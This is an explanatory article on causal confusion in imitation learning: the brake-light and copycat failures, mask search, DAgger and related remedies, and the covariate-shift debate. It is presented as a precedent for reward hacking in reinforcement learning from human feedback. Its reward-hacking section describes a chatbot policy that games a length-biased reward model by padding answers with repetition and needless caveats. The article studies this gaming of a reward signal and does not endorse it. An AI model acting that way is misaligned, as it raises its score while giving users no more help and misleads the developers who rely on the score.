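# Causal confusion in imitation learning and invariant prediction as precedents for reward hacking

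## What do observation, intervention and reward hacking mean here?

Causal confusion is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on things that accompany its target instead of the things that cause it. For example, when the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows soon after. Someone who watches the mercury can forecast storms fairly well, but pulling the mercury down with a pump does not affect the weather, because the air pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to show that one event can regularly follow another without being caused by it.

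The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from recordings of an expert. Proposed remedies came from causal machine learning, which uses explicit models of cause and effect to train predictors. Reward hacking arises in a different setting, where developers train chatbots and other AI systems to get high scores from a second model, often one that has learned to predict human judgements. The system sometimes learns to raise its score without doing what people wanted.

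### Seeing a value and setting it

Researchers write situations like the barometer's down as a structural causal model, a list of assignments with one line per variable. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the general form:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i, which the literature calls its parents. U_i is noise, meaning everything that influences X_i and that the model leaves out, and f_i is the mechanism that turns parents and noise into a value. The sign := is there because the line has a direction: the left side takes its value from the right side, and one may not turn the equation around as one could in algebra. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the list into a graph. With Z for the air pressure, X for the barometer reading and Y for the storm, the graph is

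X ← Z → Y

and the assignments are Z := U_Z, X := f(Z, U_X) and Y := g(Z, U_Y). Z is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. X is a spurious feature for predicting Y: it correlates with the target in the data and does not cause it.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model this means striking out the line for X and writing X := x instead, while every other line stays as it was. In the graph, the arrows that point into X disappear. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for this operation, and it separates two probabilities that ordinary language runs together. P(Y | X = x) is the chance of a storm on days when the barometer happens to read x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the chance of a storm if somebody forces the barometer to read x. For the graph above,

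P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(Y | z)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(Y | z) = P(Y)

The two lines differ in one factor. If we only observe the reading, it is evidence about the air pressure, so the factor is P(z | x). If we set the reading ourselves, it gives no such evidence, and the pressure keeps its ordinary distribution P(z).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 20% of days, and that storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. The mercury falls on 90% of low-pressure days and, for unrelated reasons, on 10% of other days. Then the chance of a storm is 50% on days when the mercury falls on its own, but 18% on days when somebody pushes it down. That 18% is the share of all days that have storms.

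X often has a real effect on Y as well. The graph then gains an arrow from X to Y, and the last factor in both sums becomes P(Y | x, z). The correlation in the data now combines X's effect on Y with the association due to Z. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the fairly healthy. In this doctor's records, expensive treatment is correlated with poor recovery even if the two kinds of treatment work equally well. Finding a treatment's effect requires comparing patients in the same state of health and then averaging over the states, as the do-formula does.

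Data on two variables cannot show which graph is right without further assumptions. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "something else causes both" are compatible with exactly the same observed distributions. They give the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. Switching off the first gene weakens the trait because that gene is a cause of it, while switching off the second changes nothing because it only shares a cause with the trait. Someone who just wants to predict the trait from measured gene activity can use either gene. Background knowledge or an experiment can determine which graph is right. The same encyclopedia's entry *Causal Models* (2018) explains that a randomized drug trial is an intervention in the sense used here, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug and the usual influences of education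 and health insurance on that choice are removed.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. The standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, in the hope that it will also have a low expected error

R(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P(X, Y).

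The held-out examples give an unbiased estimate of R(f), since the model has never seen them. But R(f) is defined over P(X, Y), the distribution that produced the recordings and their correlations, and it doesn't cover what happens under do(X = x). A predictor built on the second gene gets the same score as one built on the first, and a storm forecast based on the barometer does well on held-out days because nobody was tampering with barometers on those days either. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) makes the same point about imitation learning: correlates that do not cause the expert's behavior are still present in the test set, so relying on them does not hurt performance until the distribution changes. Collecting ten times as many days of weather data would make the estimate of R(f) more precise, but it still wouldn't show how well the forecast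 works when someone tampers with the barometer.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses storks as an example. The number of storks in a country helps to predict its birth rate. But the guarantees of learning theory do not cover the question of whether increasing the number of storks would raise the birth rate, because they assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones.

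However, if the model's inputs include the air pressure itself, measured without error, the barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm, and a model with enough data does not need the reading. The reading becomes useful when the pressure is missing from the inputs, or when the data are too few or too noisy to show that the pressure is enough. Kaddour and colleagues expect a capable model to use such substitutes whenever the confounder is hidden, and they do not regard this as a defect of the learning algorithm. If prediction were the only aim, there would be no reason to ignore a useful predictor.

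### Covariate shift and its opposite

In machine learning, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between the training data and new data, while the relation between input and target, P(Y | X), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of each. Two social platforms may attract different posts, but identical posts probably express the same sentiment on both, so this is covariate shift. Two newspapers based in different places may receive the same articles but sort them differently into local and world news, which is concept shift.

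Schölkopf and colleagues warn that covariate shift can cause errors even though the rule the model had to learn is still correct. A model trained on finite data tends to learn a simple function that fits well where training inputs were dense. This function can be badly wrong where training inputs were rare and new inputs are common.

Whether an intervention produces a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on the model's inputs. Suppose a prankster holds the barometer's mercury down every day. For a model whose only input is the reading, the prank causes a concept shift, because a low reading used to mean a 50% chance of a storm and now means an 18% chance. If the model also has the true air pressure as an input, the prank causes a covariate shift. The chance of a storm given both inputs is unchanged, and only the mix of pairs is different, with low readings at high pressure now far more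 common than in the records.

### Two ways to train on human behavior

Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert performs the task while a recorder stores pairs of situation and action, and supervised learning then fits a policy, a model that chooses actions, to predict what the expert did. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write the objective as

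π̂ = argmin over π of E[ loss(π(s), a) ], with (s, a) drawn from the expert's recordings,

where s is a situation and a is the expert's action in it. This is empirical risk minimization with actions as labels, and the held-out error has the meaning it had above. After training, however, the policy itself acts, and its actions help to decide which situations it meets next. de Haan and colleagues' standard example is a driving policy that has learned to brake when the brake light on the dashboard is on.

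Preference-based reward learning uses comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to demonstrate a good answer or grade one. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three typical steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses. They then fit a reward model to people's pairwise judgements. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

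The second step nearly always uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a number r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring B to A is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In robotics, where people compare whole sequences of movements, r is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fit the reward model by making the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the loss

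L(θ) = − Σ log [ exp(r_θ(winner)) / (exp(r_θ(winner)) + exp(r_θ(loser))) ]

with θ for the reward model's parameters and the sum running over all judged pairs. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it puts the winner behind by 1, the pair adds 1.31. Responses that nobody compared do not appear in the sum at all, so their scores depend on how the model happens to generalize.

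The label here is a person's choice, but the designers' target is the true reward, which usually nobody measures directly. Tien and colleagues draw this as a causal graph in which some features of a response affect the true reward, and the true reward affects the choice. Other features don't affect the true reward but may correlate with those that do. The person's biases and mistakes also affect the choice. For instance, if the person prefers confident wording, that wording can causally affect the label without contributing to the true reward. Calling a feature spurious therefore requires specifying whether the target is the label or the true reward.

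For the last step, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective:

maximize over π: E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and r_φ is the trained reward model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's responses differ from those of a reference model, typically the language model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this difference. Training a policy to score highly on a reward signal in this way is called policy optimization.

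### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains measured reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. Suppose a chatbot's reward model is trained on comparisons in which the longer answer often won because it was more complete. The reward model learns to score length. During policy optimization, the chatbot's answers grow longer with repeated points and needless caveats, and their scores rise even though they are no more helpful than before. Wang and colleagues explain that a policy exploits features like length because adding words is easier than reasoning better.

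Formal definitions are narrower. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports a definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, who call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) follows Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who consider only stand-ins that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. They call such a stand-in hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Both definitions require a loss of true reward. The chatbot with the padded answers would not count as reward hacking if its answers were merely no better, though most developers would still want to know about it.

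Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for the case closest to causal confusion, in which a reward model has a low test error but a policy optimized against it earns little true reward. Similarly, a cloned driver can have excellent held-out accuracy and drive badly. In cloning, however, the model trained on the recordings also does the driving, whereas a reward model only assigns scores, and a second model searches for behavior that scores well. Does that search amount to an intervention on the features the reward model relies on, making reward hacking another case of causal confusion? And which remedies from imitation learning and causal machine learning still work when the search can find and exploit the reward model's errors?

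## Why does a policy that predicts an expert well fail when it acts?

De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while Network B sees the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but A does so by braking whenever the light is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. But when A drives, the light stays off until A brakes, so A never starts braking. B has learned to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

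The network with more information drives worse. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale sign of causal confusion, which they call "causal misidentification".

### The graph behind the brake light

Let X_t stand for the features of the situation at time t and A_t for the expert's action. Z_t = (X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}) is the previous situation and action taken together. For the driver, the graph is

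light_t ← Z_t → pedestrian_t → A_t

The previous action determines whether the light is on now, and the previous situation largely determines where the pedestrian is now. Z_t therefore influences every current feature, and it influences the current action through the features the expert responds to. As a result, the light correlates with braking even though no arrow runs from the light to A_t. The light corresponds to the barometer, and Z_t to the air pressure.

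The action inside Z_t is the expert's while the expert drives but the policy's own once the policy drives, so the light no longer carries the same information about what an expert would do next. The link from pedestrian to braking does not change. De Haan and colleagues model this change of driver as an intervention on X_t, so the policy has to get P(A_t | do(X_t)) right instead of P(A_t | X_t). For example, switching the light on by hand would not change the expert's braking. They prove that a learner that is right about every such intervention must have the right graph, as long as the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Some critics reply that nothing here is confounded, because the policy can see everything the expert reacted to, but both sides agree that the policy fails when it drives.

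De Haan and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could recover the causal graph from the recordings alone. They used MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and gave the policy two features that the expert used and one nuisance feature, the previous action. The two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance shared 0.654. The usual procedure keeps a feature as a cause only if it still carries information about A_t once Z_t is known. Given Z_t, the causes had 0.013 and 0.019 bits left and the nuisance had 0.027, so the procedure would discard all three, and the nuisance last. The car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add nothing to Z_t even though the expert acts on them. Many real tasks have features like this, which is why the remedy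 below relies on interventions.

### More input, lower error, worse control

De Haan and colleagues ran their main experiments on MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the "confounded" version of each task, the cloned policy's input included the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari screens had no number. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

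All the cloned policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the policies in the original version approached the expert's reward, but those in the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss (error on held-out demonstrations) but earned less reward, so choosing between the two policies by validation loss would have selected the one that played worse.

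The number on the screen is an artificial example of a misleading input. For a more natural one, de Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from a driving study by Dequan Wang and others (2019), who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's recent path as an extra input and one without it.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
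| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better than the one without it, but drove little more than half as far. The collision counts varied a lot (the standard deviations were 5.72 and 2.55), so they would be weak evidence by themselves, but the policy with history did worse on all three measures of driving. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the gap, because the policy with history also predicted better on data it had not seen. Nobody in that study checked whether the policy had been copying its past movements, so causal confusion is an inference from the pattern of results.

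### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy has two stages. De Haan and colleagues first train a single network to stand in for every possible guess about the causes. With n features, a guess is a mask G of n zeros and ones, where a one means "the expert uses this feature". The policy for a given mask is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that masked features become zero. The network f also receives the mask itself. Training draws a mask at random for each example and minimizes the usual cloning error, averaged over all 2^n masks. Afterwards, anyone can obtain the policy for a particular mask by plugging that mask in.

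The second stage searches for the best mask. Trying every mask is impractical when there are many features. The Pong version has 30, which gives about a billion masks. The search gives each feature a weight and samples each mask G with probability proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where w is the vector of weights, so it favors masks that switch on features with high weights. In "policy execution" mode, the algorithm samples a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then refits the weights by linear regression on all the mask and reward pairs so far, and repeats. Finally, it returns the most probable mask.

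The "expert query" mode needs no reward. The algorithm runs a mixture of the masked policies, picks the situations where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each mask by how closely its policy matches the expert's answers. For the driver, a useful situation would be a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off. The policy keeps driving under masks that include only the light and brakes under masks that include only the pedestrian, so one answer from the expert separates them.

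On MountainCar and Hopper, both policy execution and expert queries found the true causes. Policy execution got close to the unconfounded reward after tens of episodes. GAIL, a method that trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behavior from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. GAIL learned equally well with and without the added previous action, presumably because it trains on situations its own policy brings about. On Pong and UpNDown, policy execution matched a policy trained without the number on the screen, and it improved performance on Enduro considerably. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well.

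Policy execution was thus the stronger mode, but it used the true reward. This is a major limitation, since people often turn to imitation because they have no reward to measure.

Both modes also need features that separate causes from nuisances, because no mask can remove a nuisance from a blended feature without also removing part of a cause. For images, de Haan and colleagues first trained a variational autoencoder, a compression network whose internal variables tend to describe separate aspects of a picture. They tested the effect of blending by rotating the three MountainCar features so that every input became a mix of all three. Rewards in MountainCar are negative, and values nearer zero are better. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −140 with separate features and −165 with blended ones. After 30 episodes of policy execution, the rewards were −137 and −145, respectively.

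### Policies that copy the last action

The added number in these experiments was always the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the previous action causes many of the reported cases of causal confusion, including those where nobody deliberately added it to the input. In the paper's example, a car waits at a red light, and the recorded actions are brake, brake, brake, then throttle, throttle, throttle once the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in exactly one frame, but it would never leave the intersection. According to the paper, this "copycat problem" arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its input. Two consecutive camera frames are often enough to infer it.

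Wen and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robots. The policies received joint positions but not speeds, so they needed at least two frames to determine how the robot was moving. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a clone copies its earlier actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. For Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the clone's. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started moving.

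Their fix trains three networks against each other. An encoder turns the recent frames into a summary e_t. A decoder F predicts the next action a_t from the summary. An adversary D tries to recover the previous action a_{t−1}, and the encoder learns to make D fail. A simple version of this would go too far: a_t and a_{t−1} have much in common, so deleting everything about a_{t−1} also deletes what F needs. Wen and colleagues therefore show D the correct a_t as well. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding whatever a_t already reveals, and removes only the surplus. Averaged over the recordings, the objective is

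min over encoder and F, max over D: loss(F(e_t), a_t) + λ · KL(p(e_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · loss(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t−1})

The middle term compares the summary's distribution with a standard normal distribution and penalizes every bit of information in the summary, which discourages other unnecessary details.

With this training, the mean reward rose from 592 to 1,296 on a walking robot, where the expert earned 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780. On a humanoid robot, it rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. Hopper also showed the reverse of the Pong result. A version with the adversary but without the middle term predicted held-out expert actions about ten times worse than the plain clone did, but earned 683, compared with the plain clone's 293.

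These experiments also show that more information does not always make a policy worse. Plain cloning from two frames beat plain cloning from one frame on five of the six robots. The clones lost much of history's potential benefit through copying, but usually not all of it.

The method needs no further contact with the expert or the environment, but someone has to know beforehand that the previous action is the nuisance variable. When Wen and colleagues ran the mask search with 100 episodes, it scored only 145 on Hopper, which they attributed to its failure to find separate features in these inputs. Their own method did not significantly improve results on images.

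### Where else the missing knowledge can come from

Experimenters can often control the starting state. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this control to find nuisance features without a reward or questions to the expert. In the middle of a run, almost all the variables correlate with each other because they share a past. At the first step they share hardly any past, and drawing the starting state at random removes the remaining link between the state and any nuisance features.

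Pfrommer and colleagues' algorithm uses many expert runs with random starts. It masks a feature unless some variable of the starting state is statistically dependent on both that feature and one of the expert's next few actions. They prove that, with unlimited runs and under their assumptions, the algorithm never removes a feature that the expert really uses. Their assumptions include that the expert reacts only to information about the underlying state and that the causal graph stays the same over time. The proof does not guarantee that the algorithm removes every nuisance feature, so some may remain.

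They tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart and on a two-jointed arm. A colored square or a moving dot in the corner of the image revealed the previous action. The masked policy clearly beat plain cloning on both tasks. On the cart, it did almost as well as a policy for which a person had painted over the square. On the arm, a gap remained, probably because the features were not cleanly separated. The method therefore still has the weakness of the original mask search. It also requires the experimenter to be able to set and record the starting state.

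Experts can also show what they are reacting to by where they look. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tracked players' gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. It turned the gaze points recorded around the time of each frame into a soft map of the image, and penalized the network during training when its internal activity did not match the map. The trained policy needs no eye tracker. The method's theory assumes that the expert's gaze doesn't respond to confounders, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that people get distracted.

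On 15 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, gaze training raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning, compared with 12.8% for the next best method of the same type. The paper also reports an improvement 179% greater than that of other methods, but this figure compares gains, not scores. In simulated driving, gaze training improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. It removed only part of the damage caused by showing the previous action, since in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained policy that saw this action scored lower than a plain clone that never did.

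Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer a network away from a number in the corner, where no player looks, but not away from the previous action when it shows in the movement of objects the player is watching.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask teachers for more explicit help. They use linear regression to show why demonstrations alone cannot settle what a robot should reach for. In their example, a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. Suppose the true weights W* reproduce the demonstrated actions from a matrix M of recorded inputs. If some inputs always move together, there are nonzero matrices V with MV = 0, so W* + V fits the recordings equally well. "Go to the cup" and "go to the spot beside the bowl" differ by such a V. More demonstrations with the same arrangement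 cannot distinguish these two rules, but they lead to different actions when someone moves the bowl.

In *CIVIL*, the teacher sticks small printed markers on important objects and names things aloud while demonstrating. The robot learns features that let it recover the markers' positions. It also learns from images in which software has blacked out everything the teacher did not point out. A second network then learns to produce the same features from ordinary images, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor speech.

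In one simulated task, the demonstrations had a block on the left or right of a table, and the tests also put it in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot nearly always picked up the block from the middle, while every alternative method succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of that lead may come from additional data, because Dai and colleagues also trained the second network, which works from ordinary images, on pictures of randomly placed blocks with their positions recorded but no expert actions.

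Dai and colleagues' user study is a fairer test of whether explanations are worth a teacher's time. Ten people each had five minutes per method, and produced about 11 plain demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained both methods on seven minutes of this data. The robot moved a cup to a coffee machine in more than 77% of trials with explanations and about 40% without. The tests covered only nine arrangements, and eight of the ten teachers had dealt with robots before, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

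### Robots with longer memories and larger models

Developers have since moved to much larger networks and datasets, but the problem with giving policies a history partly remains. *BPP* (Mark, Liang et al., 2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. Policies that saw only the present succeeded in 14.4% of trials on average, compared with 12.8% for policies given a plain history of past frames. The policies with history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with nothing in the gripper, replaying the demonstration regardless of what the camera showed.

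In simulation, however, policies given plain history did not fail as badly as earlier work would suggest. Mark and colleagues trace this to the now common practice of predicting a long stretch of future actions at once. When they shortened the stretch from 50 actions to 10, policies with history got much worse, while policies that received the true state of the task barely changed. Predicting a long stretch may help because repeating the last movement is a good guess for the next action but not for the next 50.

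An experiment by Mark and colleagues counts against the idea that a policy only needs to be told the right variable. A simulated robot had to type a seven-digit code, so it needed to know how many buttons it had already pressed. They added a training objective that made the network predict this number. Its predictions improved on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. The number was a real cause of the right action, but the network estimated it from cues that tracked it only in histories like the expert's.

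Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain few of them. They therefore shrink the policy's input to the present frame and the frames of key events, such as a button press. A general vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks about once a second whether a key event has happened. This raised average success on the real robot to 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for the best earlier method they tried. A person still has to specify which events matter in each task. On a task with coffee mugs, a policy given plain history did equally well once they supplied enough demonstrations.

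Large and varied data may therefore partly substitute for a causal remedy. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) added memory to π0.6, a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence trained on a broad mixture of robot recordings, images and video. The input includes past camera frames and past joint angles, which should make copying easy. The model still performed well without special training to prevent copying, and Torne and colleagues suggest that the size and diversity of the data may be the reason. *MEM* also condenses the past heavily, keeping events from several minutes ago only as a short text, so the data may not be the only reason. In *Workspace Models* (2026), however, policies that take in their full history succeeded less often as tasks required longer memory, and their success seemed to level off even as the number of demonstrations grew.

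In robot models that follow spoken or written instructions, causal confusion also appears without any history. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes models that ignore the instruction and instead act on a prominent object or repeat the action that usually goes with a familiar layout. When a scene in the training data nearly always came with the same instruction, the model could predict the action from the picture alone. *CofactVLA* compares the model's processing with and without the instruction and suppresses what the picture contributes by itself. In tests on a real robot under unfamiliar conditions, this raised the success rate by 52.3 percentage points.

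*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such failures to the way developers assemble large robot datasets from smaller ones. Each smaller dataset tends to have little variety, and the datasets differ greatly from one another. Suppose one laboratory films only drawer-opening, always from the left, and another films only cup-stacking, always from above. The camera angle then predicts the task perfectly, and adding more such recordings from both laboratories doesn't change that.

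## Is causal confusion a causal problem or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues agree with de Haan and colleagues that driving policies trained by behavior cloning rely too heavily on the previous action, but they dispute the explanation. De Haan and colleagues called the previous state and action, Z_t, a confounder. Spencer and colleagues argue that state and action are confounded only if P(A_t | do(X_t)) differs from P(A_t | X_t). In de Haan's experiments the two distributions are equal, because the policy's input contains everything the expert reacted to.

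On its own, the brake light is confounded with braking. But the policy also sees the pedestrian, and once the pedestrian is known, the light adds no information, just as a barometer adds none once the air pressure is known. Changing the driver therefore changes only how often each combination of pedestrian and light occurs, which is covariate shift.

According to the objection, then, behavioral cloning with unlimited data recovers the expert's rule if the recordings cover every combination and the network can represent that rule. A policy that relies on the light must have had too little data or a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the rule. Its few errors are concentrated in certain states, and its own actions keep leading it back to them.

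An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, with a pedestrian ahead in 2,000 of them, and the expert brakes in exactly those 2,000. The brake light lags the braking slightly, so 20 frames have a pedestrian and no light, and another 20 have the light and no pedestrian. A network that recognizes pedestrians perfectly does not need the light. But if its recognition is right in only 99% of frames, it will detect a pedestrian in about 100 of the 8,000 frames with the light off, and about 80 of those detections will be false. The best prediction in these frames is therefore that the expert does not brake. A network that follows the light is wrong in only 0.4% of the recorded frames, but it never brakes when it drives, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

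The dispute is partly about terminology. De Haan and colleagues define causal misidentification by the features a policy relies on, so a policy that relies on the wrong features because it has too little data still counts. But if Spencer and colleagues are right, more data or a better network can fix that policy without anyone working out the causal graph. They do concede that a confounder the policy cannot observe would cause failures even with unlimited data.

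### How errors compound

Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. The clone has T chances to make its first mistake. That mistake can take it into states that no demonstration covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10, whereas 100 unconnected predictions would contain 0.1 errors on average. The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

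Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset, and trains again on everything collected so far. For the driver, the new data would soon include many frames with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, all labeled "brake". If the resulting policy has error ε on the states that it visits itself, then

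J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the lane can steer back, so u is small. If one mistake sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

The quadratic bound is also weaker evidence against cloning than it seems. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and assumes that the policy class contains the expert. It proves that if the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task. In that setting, querying the expert during training brings no guaranteed improvement without further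 assumptions. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the growth can be quadratic again. The analysis leaves open what happens when the policy class does not contain the expert.

### Correcting the shift with a simulator

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, and enough data solves the problem. In the hard regime, the class does not contain the expert, and the policy reaches states the expert never visited, so someone has to ask the expert what to do in them. In the "Goldilocks" regime between the two, the model is still imperfect, but the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did. Plain cloning then performs worse than the expert by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε.

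For this middle regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which uses recorded demonstrations and a simulator but puts no further questions to the expert. Its simplest version gives each recorded example a weight:

minimize over π: E[ (ρ_π(s) / ρ_E(s)) · loss(π(s), a) ], with (s, a) drawn from the expert's recordings

Here ρ_π(s) and ρ_E(s) are the frequencies with which the policy and the expert visit state s. In the invented recording, 20 frames (0.2%) have a pedestrian ahead and the light off. A policy that never brakes might spend 20% of its frames in that situation, so each of the 20 recorded frames would count 100 times. They would outweigh the 80 false alarms by about 25 to 1, and braking would become the best prediction. If the recording contained no such frames, no weighting could help.

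The weights and the policy depend on each other, so ALICE alternates between running the current policy in the simulator, estimating the ratios, and retraining on the losses gathered so far. The policy then does worse than the expert by at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios. However, ε is the reweighted error, so the network must still be able to do well on the frames with the largest weights. A second version of the loss compares the states that follow the policy's actions with the states that followed the expert's, and a third combines the two.

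Spencer and colleagues report no tests of ALICE. They say plain cloning, which ALICE starts from, already did so well on the usual benchmarks that it left nothing to improve. With 25 demonstrations, cloning matched the expert's perfect score of 500 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and earned 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert earned 3,554. On MountainCar, one of de Haan's tasks, cloning scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against the expert's −99.6.

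This supports their claim that stronger training can remove the failure, at least on simple tasks. On two harder tasks, adding the previous action lowered the average score, from 5,349 to 4,451 on a walking robot and from 3,353 to 2,919 on a four-legged one, but results varied too much between runs to tell whether the drops are real. Their tables include none of the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues found some of their clearest failures. The two Hopper results do not conflict, because Wen and colleagues' much worse clones had no direct information about speeds.

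### When the expert sees more than the learner

The objection holds only if the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) starts with a case where it does not, in which a learner tries to imitate drivers from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers were watching.

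They reduce this to variables that are 0 or 1. Z is what the drone sees, L is the tail light and X is the driver's action. The reward is 1 if the driver chooses X = 1 when Z and L agree or X = 0 when they differ, and 0 otherwise. The driver sees both Z and L and always earns 1. For either value of Z, the light is on half the time, so the recordings show each action half the time. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly earns 0.5 on average, and so does every other policy that uses only Z. The clone's predictions are as good as its inputs allow, and more footage would not raise its reward.

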